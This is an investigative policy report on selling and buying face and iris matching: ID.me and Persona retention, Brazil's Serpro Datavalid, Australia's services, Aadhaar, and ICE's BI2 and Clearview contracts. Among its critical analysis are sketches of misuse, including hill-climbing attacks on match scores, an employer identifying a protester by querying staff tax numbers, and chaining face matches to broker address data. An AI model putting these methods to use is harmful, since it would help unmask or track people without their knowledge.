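The best argument for keeping face data is that it lets companies search for duplicate faces, the practice that embarrassed ID.me in 2022. A fraudster with a hundred stolen identities can put their own photo on a hundred forged licences and pass every one-to-one comparison between selfie and licence. Turbeville argues that only biometrics with a duplicate-face search can stop this kind of attack at scale. The search works if the fraudster keeps using the same face, but someone who generates a new face for each claim would escape it, and the defence would then depend on the liveness check.

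Duplicate searches also produce more false matches as the gallery grows. Suppose a verifier stores 50 million faces and sets the false match rate at one in a million. An honest new applicant would match about 50 strangers. To hold false matches to one per thousand applicants, the company would need a false match rate of about one in 50 billion, or some other way to tell lookalikes from thieves.

These searches also require the company to keep a gallery of past applicants' faces. If ID.me deletes a taxpayer's face data within 48 hours, it cannot recognise that face in a fraudulent application the following month. Company officials complained to GAO that the IRS's privacy rules had weakened defences against fraud and were not supported by data. In May 2026 Biometric Update reported that the IRS was considering a reversal, which would let ID.me keep face data for the life of an account and up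 to 36 months afterwards. The plan appeared to include one-to-many matching. Government officials could get the data only through legal process, and only for law enforcement or inspector general investigations. Nearly everyone in such a gallery would be an ordinary taxpayer, because the company has to keep honest applicants' faces to find the few faces that recur.

Companies also share their suspicions of fraud. Under a separate contract, ID.me sends the IRS an hourly report on fraudulent parties who got past its checks, and also reports accounts it has suspended. The IRS committed $8.2 million to these services between August 2020 and August 2024. Persona tells UK residents that it will share their data with fraud prevention agencies, and that they could lose access to "certain services, finance or employment" if fraud is detected. A mistaken report could therefore affect someone well beyond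 the site where they took the selfie, even if it doesn't include their photo.

Reusable identities have a clearer benefit for users. Someone with a Persona Wallet or an ID.me account does not have to photograph a passport for every new service, and fewer companies need to collect one. But each business that receives data from a Persona Wallet controls its own copy. The provider can also build up a record of where people sign in. The Social Security Administration says, in a description of its online records-request system quoted by FedScoop, that both the agency and ID.me keep information on the transaction.

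Companies have different policies on using personal data for research and model training. Persona rules out training AI on personal data. Google lets people choose whether it may use their selfie video to improve its services. Spain's data protection authority fined Yoti in a decision that found users of its app "consent by default" to research use of their biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *Spain’s AEPD fines Yoti*. The case concerned account setup, where Yoti compares a selfie with a stored template, not Yoti's age estimates.

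That finding, ID.me's admission and GAO's account of the fraud reports are evidence of what companies have done, while privacy notices mostly show what they may do. AuthenticID reserves the right to share some biometric information with affiliates, partners and vendors, but this wording alone is not evidence that it shares face data with anyone for a new purpose. Promises not to sell face data also have limits. Persona says it will not sell or trade face scans, but the same passage allows it to disclose them under a warrant or subpoena.

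### Fraud, access and consent

The case for checking selfies against identity documents is strong in principle, since a stolen Social Security number should not be enough to collect someone else's tax refund, but the figures supporting it are weaker. ID.me's *Statement for the Record* says that estimated fraud fell by 10 to 29% "as a percentage of overall claims applications" when the company introduced the selfie step during the pandemic, and that four states credited the company with preventing $210 billion in fraud. A fall in suspicious applications probably reflects deterred thieves, but some honest people also give up when a website asks for a selfie. The dollar figure depends on guesses about how many blocked claims the states would otherwise have paid.

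Some evidence suggests that the checks also widen access. Charles Rettig, then the IRS commissioner, testified in 2022 that about 70% of users got through with ID.me, against about 40% under the previous system. Getting through online could save people who live far from an office a long trip. One of ID.me's own measures, the "true pass rate", excludes people who abandon the process. GAO found that the IRS had neither set measurable goals for the programme nor documented an evaluation of its results.

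Criminals can also commit fraud using a genuine selfie and genuine documents. Corbit describes how Erica Worthy applied for an airline job during the pandemic, not knowing it was fake, and followed a link to ID.me, where she uploaded her documents and took a selfie. The criminals used her verification to claim unemployment benefits in California, which led to a hold on the real benefits she was receiving in Florida. A liveness check could not have detected this, because Worthy herself was in front of the camera.

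The main privacy objection is that users have little real choice. Corbit calls it "forced consent" when an agency makes people submit biometric data to a private company to get a service. Under ID.me's biometric policy (2022), people could decline but might then be unable to use the services for certain purposes. Albert Fox Cahn, a privacy lawyer quoted by FedScoop, objected that people should not have to give up biometrics to see public records they have a right to see.

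How serious this is depends on what people lose by refusing. A LinkedIn user who skips verification can still use the site, while a bondholder who refuses ID.me has no other electronic way to redeem savings bonds. Moving everyone to Login.gov would address the senators' complaint about oversight by making the checks subject to the laws that apply to public agencies. It would not by itself let people avoid the selfie check, because Login.gov earned its certification under a standard that called for a biometric comparison. Login.gov also lets people verify their identity in person at some post offices, which gives anyone who can reach one a more meaningful choice than a consent button does.

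## Governments that sell matching against official photos

Companies can catch forged licences that carry the fraudster's own portrait by comparing a customer's selfie with the photo in the government's records, which the forger can't change. Brazil sells this check to businesses. Australia has built a similar service and passed a law to open it to private companies. India lets approved companies check faces against its national identity database.

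### How a Datavalid check works

The Brazilian service is called Datavalid. Serpro, a state-owned company that runs many of the federal government's databases, launched it in 2017 to check names, birth dates and document details. It added face matching the next year, as it announced in *DataValid agrega serviço de biometria facial*, and the banks Votorantim and Original signed up early. Serpro's product manager gave the example of someone who asks a bank for a loan or a large withdrawal. The bank sends Serpro a photo of the person, and Serpro compares it with the one in the national register of driving licences, which then held over 68 million photos. According to Serpro's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the service can check about 83.7 million licences.

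The bank must also send the person's CPF, the Brazilian taxpayer number. In its sales slides, *Validação biométrica e cadastral com informações Oficiais do Governo Federal*, Serpro calls the CPF the search key and makes the other fields optional. The software therefore compares the selfie with one stored photo, which makes this face verification. It returns a similarity score from 0 to 100% in about two seconds on average. Serpro rates the probability of a match as very high at 93% and above, high from 85 to 93%, low from 32 to 85%, and very low below 32%. The bank decides what score to accept.

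Businesses now have to declare why they want to check someone's data. Serpro's *Webinar Técnico Datavalid V5* (2026) sets out the steps for a new version scheduled to start on 14 June 2026. The business first registers its purpose, such as opening accounts, and its legal basis for using the data. It receives an ID that it can reuse for every check with the same purpose. For each check, it must also get a new token from a consent manager, which records that the person agreed to the check or knew about it. Senatran, the national traffic agency, accredits these managers. Serpro rejects requests without both the ID and the token. People can then look up on a government website who checked their data, when and for what purpose.

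Serpro's sales page lists banks, shops, insurers, car rental firms, airlines and transport apps as users. Some businesses reach the service through an intermediary. Biometric Update's *Serpro signs up Persona for Brazilian biometric ID verification database* (2022) reported that Persona, a US verification company, connected its platform to Serpro's that year. A customer may see only a bank's app while the selfie goes to Persona and then to Serpro. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said fraudsters in Brazil regularly use forged government documents, which is the problem that an official photo addresses best.

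### Prices and revenue

Serpro charges for each check, with no monthly subscription. The prices below, in Brazilian reais, come from a list that was online in April 2024.

| Number of checks | Text details only | Face | Face, plus reading a photo of the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 999 | 0.80 | 1.68 | 2.37 |
| 10,000 to 49,999 | 0.73 | 1.53 | 2.07 |
| 100,000 to 299,999 | 0.62 | 1.31 | 1.81 |
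| 1 million to 2.5 million | 0.47 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Over 4 million | 0.39 | 0.82 | 1.29 |

The smallest customers paid roughly 33 US cents per face check at the exchange rate of the time, and the largest paid half that. New customers could cancel within 30 days, or before reaching 3,000 queries, and pay nothing.

Brazil also charges for showing the official images. A fee order by Senatran (2026) sets prices for queries to the licence and vehicle registers, and the most expensive class of query shows images such as a person's photo, signature or fingerprints. These queries cost R$2.74 each for the first 50,000 and R$0.72 each beyond 3 million. The order doesn't show how many businesses get this access. Under rules from Senatran (2025), companies that need sensitive data should normally get a comparison instead of the raw data, and Senatran may approve access to the raw data only in exceptional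 cases.

Revenue from Datavalid alone is hard to establish. Biometric Update's *Brazil's Serpro surges past revenue targets, expands global digital ID partnerships* (2025) reported that Serpro had earned $4.8 million by the end of October 2025, against a target of $3.4 million for the year. The figure came from Serpro's manager for international markets and appears to cover only foreign sales, which include consultancy and about six other data services. Sales within Brazil are probably larger. In May 2020, when Datavalid had 216 client companies, Serpro counted over 3.7 million validations in a month. Even at R$0.39 each, the lowest price on the later list, these would bring in about R$1.4 million a month.

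### The copies that Biovalid keeps

Serpro also sells Biovalid, which uses Datavalid to compare faces and adds a liveness check so that a business can verify someone remotely. Under Serpro's *Privacy Notice* for Biovalid, last updated in June 2022, the company stores both the photo it received and the licence photo it retrieved for comparison. It keeps them for five years for auditing, but doesn't store the image used for the liveness check.

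There is a reasonable case for keeping an audit copy, because if a customer later denies taking out a loan, an investigator can compare the two faces and judge whether the software was right. But each check also creates another copy of an official photo outside the licence register, stored with a recent picture of the same person. Five years is also longer than any limit in the private companies' policies described earlier, which generally allowed three at most. People can ask Serpro which organisations received their data, but they can't have the images deleted by withdrawing consent, because Serpro relies on other legal grounds for processing them.

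### Error rates and transgender people

The Brazilian digital rights group Coding Rights used freedom of information requests to ask how often Serpro's face matching fails. Silva and Varon report in *Threats in the usage of facial recognition technologies for authenticating transgender identities* that Serpro gave no error rates for Datavalid or Biovalid and said that accuracy would depend on how the services were used. The researchers replied that a company selling such a service should at least have an average error rate.

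Coding Rights was mainly concerned that transgender people could be locked out of services. Someone's face may change during gender transition while their licence photo stays the same. If the match score then falls below the level that a bank or public agency requires, the person has to prove their identity some other way, perhaps by explaining their transition to a stranger. The group also surveyed trans activists, and 19 of the 21 who answered the question thought face recognition could operate in a transphobic way. The full study says these answers are only impressions and have no statistical weight, so they are evidence of distrust but not of how often the software fails.

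According to the study, the social security agency said that a trial of Serpro's technology had validated only 64.32% of the biometrics taken. Some of the other people may have had a bad photo or no usable licence photo on file, and some may have been impostors, so the software didn't necessarily reject them wrongly. But whatever the reasons, a system that fails to validate more than a third of attempts needs a good alternative.

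Serpro told Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian news site, that its software learns from points on the face and can tell even identical twins apart. Twins are a known source of false matches, but Serpro's claim doesn't answer the researchers' question, because software strict enough to separate twins could be more likely to reject a person whose face has changed.

Serpro has since published error rates for version 2 of Datavalid, based on about 30,000 comparisons of its own test images. Roughly half the comparisons were between images of the same person and half between images of different people. The last column gives the approximate number of errors behind each pair of rates, calculated from this split.

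| Lowest score accepted | False match rate | False non-match rate | Approximate number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.059% | 0.022% | 9 false matches, 3 false rejections |
| 90% | 0.039% | 0.249% | 6 false matches, 37 false rejections |
| 93% | 0.006% | 2.783% | 1 false match, 417 false rejections |

Serpro was right that accuracy depends partly on the client, because a business that sets the threshold at 93% instead of 85% rejects over a hundred times as many genuine customers. But that was a poor reason to publish nothing, since a seller can give the rates for each threshold, as the table shows. The lowest false match rate seems to rest on a single error, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. Serpro's promotional figures need even more caution, because its sales slides describe 38 errors in 10,000 comparisons as more than 99.99% correct, when the right figure is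 99.62%.

The published rates aren't broken down by race, sex or gender identity, so they can't show whether the complaint about transgender users is justified. NIST's good results on old mugshots can't show this either, because transition can change a face in ways that ageing doesn't.

### Australia's face-matching services

Australia separates the kinds of check more clearly. The Attorney-General's Department runs a Document Verification Service, which compares the text on a document with the issuing agency's record and usually answers yes or no. Its Face Verification Service also compares a photo of the person with the image on their document, and requires their express consent. The department's *About our services* lists only passports and Western Australian driving licences as documents the face service can check.

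Passport images stay with the agency that issued them, and a central hub relays requests and answers. The states and territories issue driver licences, so the Attorney-General's Department runs the National Driver Licence Facial Recognition Solution, a central store of templates computed from the states' photos. Western Australia was the first state to contribute. The department's *IVS Newsletter* (2026) reported in June that South Australia and Victoria had also signed agreements and were connecting their systems, while the other states and territories were still considering whether to join.

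Under the Identity Verification Services Act 2023, anyone using the services must sign a participation agreement, and each use must be reasonable, necessary and proportionate to the organisation's work. The Act lets private companies use face verification on these terms, but in June 2026 they were still waiting for the agreements, which the department expected to have ready later that year. Intermediaries had begun building test connections. The newsletter listed no prices.

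| Year to June | Text checks | Face verifications | Agencies using face verification | Face identifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 121,537,990 | 1,943,804 | 6 | 74 |
| 2025 | 133,140,077 | 2,492,804 | 1 | 0 |

These figures come from the department's annual reports for 2023–24 and 2024–25. Face verification grew by 28%, but text checks were still over fifty times as common in 2024–25. The text service had 2,109 private-sector users that year, and they are an obvious market once the department opens face checks to companies.

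The department also has a Face Identification Service, which searches for one face among many government records. It may run these searches only to protect people with a legally assumed identity, such as protected witnesses. An agency might need to know whether a search would connect a witness's new passport with an old one. The department describes the service as "not currently operational", and all 74 searches in the table came from requests made before the Act took effect.

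This legal limit matters because a central store of licence templates could also be searched to identify strangers. Australian Government Architecture's *National Driver Licence Facial Recognition Solution* lists managing and preventing crime among the store's purposes, a much broader aim than protecting witnesses. The limit could change. Two official reviews of the Act and its privacy protections are due to finish by 14 June 2027, and they will also consider whether to add civil penalties for organisations that break their agreements.

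### India's Aadhaar

India's version is much larger. Aadhaar is a national identity number linked to a central record of the holder's face, fingerprints and irises. A phone app captures the person's face, and the Unique Identification Authority of India compares it with the photo stored under that number. The Supreme Court restricted private companies' use of Aadhaar in 2018, but rules issued in January 2025 let more of them apply for access through a government ministry, for purposes that include innovation and "ease of living". The government counted about 194 million face authentications in July 2025, more than 75 times Australia's annual total. Some approved users can also get the person's name, address and photo, along with the yes or no result, through an electronic version of the customer check.

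### What a score gives away

Serpro's main privacy argument is that a business gets a score and never sees any of the person's data. This is largely true of the official photo in an ordinary Datavalid check, but the government also learns which business the person is dealing with. Senatran requires Serpro to record every access, and the request format has a field for the tax number of the company that deals with the customer, even if an intermediary such as Persona sends the query. Serpro's international manager says online gaming companies use its data services too. Over several years, the log could show where someone banks, borrows, flies and gambles.

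The same log lets people find out about checks they didn't expect, so deleting it would remove a useful protection. Australia's department says it can't see what requests contain or track anyone's use of its services, although its hubs keep some transaction data for a limited time for audits. This gives people more privacy from the government, but it may leave them more dependent on auditors to discover misuse.

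A high score also benefits the business, because the government has in effect confirmed that the selfie shows the person the customer claims to be. Suppose a million people apply to a bank and 1% of them are impostors. At Serpro's published rates for a 93% threshold, about 962,000 genuine customers and, on average, fewer than one impostor would pass. Skilled fraudsters would do better, since they can choose victims who look like them or use generated images. Even so, the bank could end up with its own collection of reliably named faces without receiving any official photos.

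A business could also misuse verification to identify a stranger. An employer with a picture of an unknown protester and the CPF numbers of its 500 staff could submit the picture 500 times, once with each number, and see who scores highest. This would cost R$840 at the small-customer price, and the expected number of false matches at a 93% threshold would be only 0.03. If the protester worked there and had a driving licence, the employer would probably find them.

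Brazil's newer rules make this harder. Senatran approves each use in advance and bans generic purposes. Every query also needs its own token, so all 500 employees could find the check in their history. But a business may collect consent in its own app and pass the record to the consent manager. A dishonest business could presumably invent the consent, and this would go undetected unless an employee looked at the website or an auditor noticed the pattern.

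Numerical scores also allow an attack that yes-or-no answers mostly prevent, which security researchers call hill climbing. An attacker makes small changes to an artificial face, submits each version and keeps the changes that raise the score. After enough queries, the picture may come to resemble the stored photo, at least by the software's measure. Limits on repeated queries for the same person would make this difficult, and there is no public evidence that anyone has done it to Datavalid. Still, most businesses only need to know whether a customer passed, so Serpro could return the band and withhold the exact percentage.

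### Consent to a photo required for a licence

Joana Varon of Coding Rights told Congresso em Foco that Brazilians had provided their photos in order to drive, and that Serpro had then turned them into a product. Serpro says it doesn't share the database and only uses it internally to validate information. That addresses concerns about copying, but Varon was objecting to the new purpose. Under Senatran's own rules, using data for a new purpose is "secondary use", which requires either an assessment that the purpose is compatible with the original one or a new legal justification.

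Consent can apply when a photo enters the database and when somebody checks against it. Australia asks for consent only for the check. According to Service SA's *National Driver Licence Facial Recognition Solution*, the state automatically includes South Australian licence holders' details and they can't opt out, but an organisation needs their express consent for every check. Brazil is less strict about checks. Its rules call for consent only "when required" and otherwise let a business rely on another legal basis, as long as the person is made aware of the use.

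Brazil's rules require businesses asking for consent to explain the consequences of refusing, but, as with ID.me, people have little real choice without another way to get the service. Many businesses must already have another way to verify customers, because Serpro can match faces only for people with a driving licence, and Brazil has over 200 million taxpayer records but fewer than half as many licences. A bank that can verify customers who have no licence could offer the same method to licence holders who would rather not use face matching.

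Consenting to each check doesn't protect people when the government shares the database itself. In 2020 the Brazilian Socialist Party (PSB) asked the Supreme Court to stop Serpro from giving the federal intelligence agency the licence records of more than 76 million people, including their photos. According to PSB's *ARGUIÇÃO DE DESCUMPRIMENTO DE PRECEITO FUNDAMENTAL*, the plan also included monthly updates, and both agencies defended it under a 2019 decree on data sharing. The court ruled in 2022 that federal bodies may share personal data only for specific and legitimate purposes. Drivers would still not see such access on the website that lists checks by banks and shops, because Senatran's rules exclude access for investigations, intelligence, public security and road safety.

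## How agencies buy access to private biometric databases

US federal agencies often buy searches from private companies, whereas Brazil's government sells face matching to businesses. One of the best-documented purchases involves the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, whose fine pattern differs from person to person. BI2 Technologies, a Massachusetts company, pools iris scans from local jails and sells access to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports immigrants. The trade would work the same way with faces, which BI2's devices also capture, along with fingerprints.

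### From a jail to an immigration officer

In *ICE is spending millions of dollars on iris scanners* (Anderson, 2026), the former Colorado sheriff Justin Smith describes his jail's scanner as a camera on a pole that people looked into when they arrived for booking. BI2's software computes a template from the image of the eye, as face recognition software does from a face, and the company says it returns a result in about eight seconds. According to Project Salt Box's *ICE Plans to Deploy 1,570 Additional Iris Scanners Nationwide Under No-Bid Contract*, the scanner works at 10 to 15 inches, so it couldn't identify a stranger in a distant crowd. BI2 says its system is "not a surveillance technology" and that people always know about the scan, though a prisoner who knows about it may not be free to refuse.

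BI2 runs the database under agreements with the local agencies that supply the records. More than 247 agencies had enrolled people by August 2025, according to ICE's *Statement of Objectives* (2025). A match brings up the person's arrest and jail history, including mugshots, aliases and charges, so a scan in one county can reveal an arrest in another. In 2023 BI2 gave sheriffs in 31 border counties free access to its mobile app. Free access probably makes commercial sense for BI2, because every jail that joins adds records it can offer to other customers. Other public bodies pay. For example, a State of Maine procurement form shows a one-year contract for BI2's iris technology from July 2023.

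A booking record shows only that a jail took someone in. Some of these people are never convicted, but their scans can still end up in the database.

### What ICE got for $25 million

ICE posted its latest request on Friday 8 May 2026 and wanted BI2's offer by the following Tuesday, according to G2Xchange's *Sole Source* (2026). On 22 May it awarded the company a contract, which GovContractFinder's *Sole Source* (2026) lists at $25,112,150. The contract runs for a year from 1 June.

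Biometric Update's *ICE contract secures nationwide access to private iris biometric database* reports that the contract gives ICE 1,570 scanners and access to 5.025 million booking records on more than 1.5 million people. ICE can have unlimited users, run unlimited searches and download records in bulk. The contract also requires BI2 to help ICE set up real-time alerts based on criteria that ICE defines. A September 2025 contract offered the same access but only 200 scanners.

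| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $4.6 million | $25.1 million |
| Scanners | 200 | 1,570 |
| Price per person in the database | about $3 | about $17 |
| Price per booking record | about $0.92 | about $5 |

Both prices include equipment and technical support, so the data alone costs less than the prices shown in the table. ICE quoted the same number of records both times, so most of the extra money probably went on scanners. If the licence cost the same in both years, each additional scanner cost about $15,000 and the licence about $1.6 million, or roughly $1 per person. These are rough estimates because the award notice gives only a single total.

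Bulk downloads are unusual in this market, where sellers prefer to answer queries and keep the records themselves. If ICE keeps the records it downloads, it could still search them after the licence ends, and those searches wouldn't appear in BI2's logs. Biometric Update's *Sole source contract to Bi2 expands ICE's use of biometric surveillance* noted in 2025 that ICE hadn't specified whether it would copy records into DHS systems. The alerts also do more than identify someone during a stop. For example, ICE could ask to be notified when any jail in the network books a person it is looking for.

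Some local police can use the system too, if their departments have agreed to help enforce immigration law under the 287(g) programme. A county jail's record can therefore pass through BI2 and ICE to a deputy in another state.

### Who limits the searches

BI2 may not use data from ICE's searches for its own purposes or share it with anyone, and it must delete each image as soon as it has looked for a match. It may not use templates or results from these searches for other customers, and it can keep a record of the searches only as an audit log. These terms stop BI2 from adding the people ICE scans to the database it sells, and prevent other customers from learning whom ICE is interested in.

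The contract documents put far fewer limits on ICE. Users have to accept a list of permitted uses when they log in, but the list is ICE's own. BI2 must keep monitoring data for at least 180 days, which could help an auditor, but Project Salt Box found no requirement for an independent audit or other outside review. In 2025 Biometric Update reported that ICE hadn't published a privacy assessment specific to BI2's system.

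Department-wide rules are also uncertain. In February 2025 DHS removed its face recognition directive from its website. Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* cites staff of a federal oversight board as saying that DHS hadn't clarified the directive's status. FedScoop's *ICE to spend $25M on iris recognition technology* reports that in February 2026 the DHS inspector general began auditing how biometric data is collected, stored and shared. The White House has since proposed a large cut to the inspector general's funding and staff.

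ICE also bought the service before BI2 had completed FedRAMP, the standard security review that cloud services for federal agencies normally go through. BI2 has still not completed it, and ICE requires only a draft plan for working towards it.

### Contracts with Clearview AI

The table lists some of Clearview's federal sales and two that agencies were planning in September 2026. The figures come from the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, HigherGov (2026), SamSearch, Will's *Interior to use facial recognition AI for missing and murdered persons* (2026), and FPDS's *List of contracts matching your search criteria* (2026), a printout from the federal procurement database.

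| Buyer | Date | Value or size |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | December 2021 | $18,000 |
| US Marshals Service | February 2024 to April 2025 | $95,000 in three payments |
| CBP | June 2025 | $45,000 in two orders |
| ICE | September 2025 | up to $9.2 million |
| CBP | February 2026 | $225,000 |
| State Department, for Ukraine | March 2026 | $9.5 million over two years |
| Bureau of Indian Affairs | planned, September 2026 | 6 accounts |
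| CBP | planned, from 30 September 2026 | 15 licences |

ICE initially committed $3.75 million of its $9.2 million contract with Clearview AI. Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract* lists the contract's purposes as investigating child sexual exploitation and assaults on officers. But the contract documents quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project refer to "a broad range of investigations", including finding and arresting suspects.

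ICE staff were already considering wider uses when the agency bought three Clearview accounts in June 2019. The ACLU of Northern California obtained emails from that month in which staff imagined extending the searches to any "person-of-interest categories" they wished. ICE also consulted Clearview before considering contract wording that would justify broader use. A stated purpose such as child protection can explain why an agency bought the software, but it limits later searches only if the agency enforces it.

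CBP has gone from placing small orders to buying for its National Targeting Center, which looks for travellers who may pose a threat. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project concludes from the February contract that analysts will use face searches in everyday intelligence work as well as investigations. The next order was for fifteen licences. The US Army's special forces headquarters paid $75,000 for five licences in 2025. At that rate, fifteen would cost $225,000, the same as CBP's February contract.

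The Bureau of Indian Affairs, part of the Interior Department, wants its six accounts for cases of missing and murdered Indigenous people, human trafficking and online crimes against children. The bureau was already using Clearview when the September notice announced its intention to buy. In a July privacy assessment, the U.S. Department of the Interior (2026) described how trained staff upload photos and follow the links to develop leads. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) also reported the earlier use.

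The State Department buys access to Clearview AI for police in other countries. Its order for Ukraine includes a Russian-language database and is slightly larger than ICE's deal. In June 2026 it was preparing to buy licences for Colombian police, according to Biometric Update's *State Department moves to buy Clearview AI licenses for Colombia police*.

### What procurement records leave out

US agencies normally have to invite competing offers. They can make a sole-source award, without competition, when only one supplier can reasonably meet the need, but they have to justify the choice in writing. Biometric Update's *ICE prepares sole-source facial recognition deal with Clearview AI* explains that ICE used this exception for Clearview. Rivals may still get a chance to object, but it is often short. The Interior Department posted its notice on a Friday and gave other companies until noon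 on Tuesday to show that they could do the work.

An agency buying access to a private database can easily claim the exception to competitive bidding, because no competitor has the same records. Biometric Update's *ICE expands field biometric identification with $25M iris recognition contract* reports another argument from ICE, that it needed devices compatible with the BI2 equipment it already had. ICE had bought that equipment without competition, and then used the purchase to justify the next one. Even when an agency invites competing bids, it may receive only one, as the State Department did for its Ukrainian order.

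Procurement records generally show who paid whom, how much and when, but rarely how many searches an agency ran, whom it searched for or how many matches were wrong. When a licence is unlimited, the price doesn't indicate the number of searches. Descriptions of purchases can also be very short. One NASA purchase was listed only as "Clearview AI license", and documents obtained for 404 Media's *Here Is NASA's Contract With Clearview AI* later revealed more.

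Some purchases don't appear under Clearview's name. The Ukrainian order went to a reseller called Tsymmetry. The Army's 2026 licences came through Octaris, a Virginia intelligence company that Poulson identified in *CIA-linked private intel firm resold Clearview AI licenses to U.S. Special Forces*. *Green Berets are now using Clearview AI's facial recognition* (Poulson) also reports a $150,000 payment for Clearview inside a $482 million Army contract with the weapons maker BAE Systems.

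Spending records also omit free accounts. In early 2020, 270 CBP employees had registered with Clearview although CBP had no contract with it, according to Biometric Update's *Thousands of face biometrics searches without oversight enabled by Clearview market strategy*. That report adds that 69 public bodies told BuzzFeed News their staff didn't use Clearview and later reversed their answer.

### From a face to an address and a car

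A face match may give an officer only a name, but data brokers can often supply the address or vehicle the officer needs to find the person. Suppose a Clearview search leads to a web page that names the person in a photo. The officer enters the name in a broker's database, uses an age or a city to choose among people with that name, and gets a home address and perhaps a car registered there. A number-plate camera may then show where the car has been. The face software and the broker's database don't need to be connected, because the officer can enter the name by hand.

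In September 2026 ICE awarded a $125 million contract to Thomson Reuters Special Services, part of the company that owns the Reuters news agency. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* that the contract will let ICE monitor a million people. ICE had asked prospective suppliers for court and property records, social media posts, travel data and locations, along with the supplier's own data. An officer could use such a service to keep following someone identified by a face search, instead of looking up an address once.

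Face images weren't among the examples ICE gave, though its list was incomplete. *ICE's $125M Thomson Reuters deal adds data layer to identity targeting systems* (Kimery, 2026) links the award to the growth of ICE's investigative and biometric systems. Officers can combine a face match with Thomson Reuters data, but public documents don't show how often they do. *Clearview stories* (Cushing and Masnick) reports that a leaked document listed face recognition apps and smartphone location data among the tools available across ICE. BI2's system combines some of the data directly by also letting agents search driving licence and number-plate information.

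In 2019 Clearview itself paid a data broker $918,000 for 690 million arrest records that were to include home addresses, Social Security numbers and 390 million photos. The purchase failed, and Clearview went to court to get its money back, as Biometric Update's *Clearview seeks refund for failed bulk purchase of SSNs, facial photos* reports. The agreed price was about a quarter of a cent per photo. Prices that low would do little to stop a company from attaching names and addresses to a very large collection of faces.

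### Buying data and demanding it

Agencies can also force companies to hand over data. An agency can subpoena records relevant to an investigation, often without asking a judge first. If the company refuses, the agency must persuade a court to enforce the subpoena. To get a search warrant, investigators have to convince a judge that there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Subpoenas and warrants normally concern particular people or records.

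An agency that buys access doesn't have to justify each search to an outsider. ICE can search BI2's database for anyone its officers encounter without approval from anyone outside the agency. Lawyers disagree about whether an agency can avoid a warrant by paying for data. Payment also changes the company's incentives. A business that receives a subpoena may resist it to keep its customers' trust, but agencies are BI2 and Clearview's customers and pay them for access.

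Companies that check selfies for banks and websites don't generally sell searches of their customers' faces to police, but ID.me and Persona can disclose face data under a subpoena or warrant. Google and other large internet companies publish counts of such demands in transparency reports. ID.me, Persona and Yoti don't appear to publish any, so outsiders can't tell how many selfies, if any, agencies have requested from them.

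### Speed, coverage and missing people

Speed is the best-supported reason for buying BI2's service. Smith told Anderson that his deputies found the mobile app particularly useful when they were looking for a specific person and encountered someone who had no identification. Without the app, they would have had to take that person into custody for fingerprinting. A quick scan can also help officers release someone they stopped by mistake.

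The same speed lets officers check people they had no prior reason to suspect. In autumn 2025, immigration officers raided the Chicago apartment building where Norelly Mejías Cáceres lived with her husband and young son. She says they pointed a phone at her face and asked her to open her eyes wide. Her lawyer, Nicole Hallett, believes this was an iris scan and objects that the government "knew nothing" about Mejías until then. The officers identified and detained Mejías, and the government later deported her. It isn't clear that BI2's records were used to identify her, because she had a pending asylum claim and DHS normally collects biometrics from asylum applicants itself.

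ICE's argument about coverage is harder to assess. The agency says BI2 has booking records that may be missing from federal databases. But jails usually send arrest fingerprints to the FBI, which shares them with DHS, so many of the same people are probably in federal databases already. ICE hasn't published how many are missing.

ICE also cites 99% accuracy for BI2's system but doesn't say what kind of error accounts for the other 1%. It can't be the false match rate for a single comparison, because a search of 1.5 million people would then return about 15,000 false matches. Biometric Update traces many of ICE's claims to BI2's marketing and notes that the FBI certification ICE mentions mainly concerns image quality.

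Finding missing people is a strong reason to want Clearview, at least in principle. The Bureau of Indian Affairs estimates that about 4,200 cases of missing and murdered Indigenous people remain unsolved. A missing teenager may appear in a stranger's recent online photo that investigators with only a name would never find. Interior's notice and privacy assessment explain what the software could do, but Will reports no figures on how many people it has helped the bureau find.

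*Clearview AI, Sole-Source* (U.S. Army, 2020), a memo from a criminal intelligence unit, gives a rare figure for results, a 15 to 25% increase in success at identifying suspects, victims and witnesses during a trial of Clearview. The unit wrote the memo to justify buying 15 licences without competition. The figure would be more convincing if the memo also gave the number of cases and the number of identifications that later proved wrong. Interior could collect better evidence by recording which of its own searches led to identifications that investigators then confirmed by other means.

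## How photos taken for identity checks come to be used to identify strangers

Governments already hold photos of most adults, so they don't have to buy every face they search. People supplied these photos in order to drive, travel or apply for a visa. The photos are often better than scraped pictures for identifying a stranger, because each comes with a name and date of birth that an official has checked. They also cover people who have never been arrested and who post nothing online.

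### Driving licences and the FBI

In 2017 the FBI had access to driving-licence photos from at least 18 US states as well as millions of mugshots, according to Nextgov's *Who Owns Your Face?*. At a congressional hearing that year, Representative Jason Chaffetz said that 80% of the photos in the FBI's face recognition network were "noncriminal entries". Kimberly Del Greco, an FBI official, told the same hearing that the system searched "law enforcement photos" and merely automated the old practice of searching mugshots by hand. Her description does not fit the licence photos, which drivers had given to a motor vehicle agency.

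The FBI said it used matches only as investigative leads, and it had good reason to be cautious. Chaffetz said that about one search in seven returned only innocent people even though the right person was in the database. GAO reviewed the system in 2016 and found that the FBI didn't track its false positive rate. Face recognition has improved greatly since then, so the one-in-seven figure is a poor guide to the FBI's searches today. The count of 18 states is also nine years old.

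According to Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026), the immigration officers' phone app of the same name can reportedly reach state driver records through Nlets, a network for exchanging police data. The group couldn't establish whether the app also matches faces against the licence photos. ACLU of Wisconsin lists those photos among the app's connections, but that could mean either that the app searches them by face or that officers can open a licence record only after the app has supplied a name. If officers need a name first, the licence photos don't help them identify anyone new. If the app searches by face, officers could identify any licensed driver in a participating state from a snapshot.

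### British passports

To search passport photos, British police must send a request to the Passport Office, which decides each case and runs the search. Wilding and Hymas revealed in *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database* that the searches dated back to at least 2019. The database covered 46 million passport holders. Using a freedom of information request, they counted 391 searches, more than 300 of them in the first nine months of 2023.

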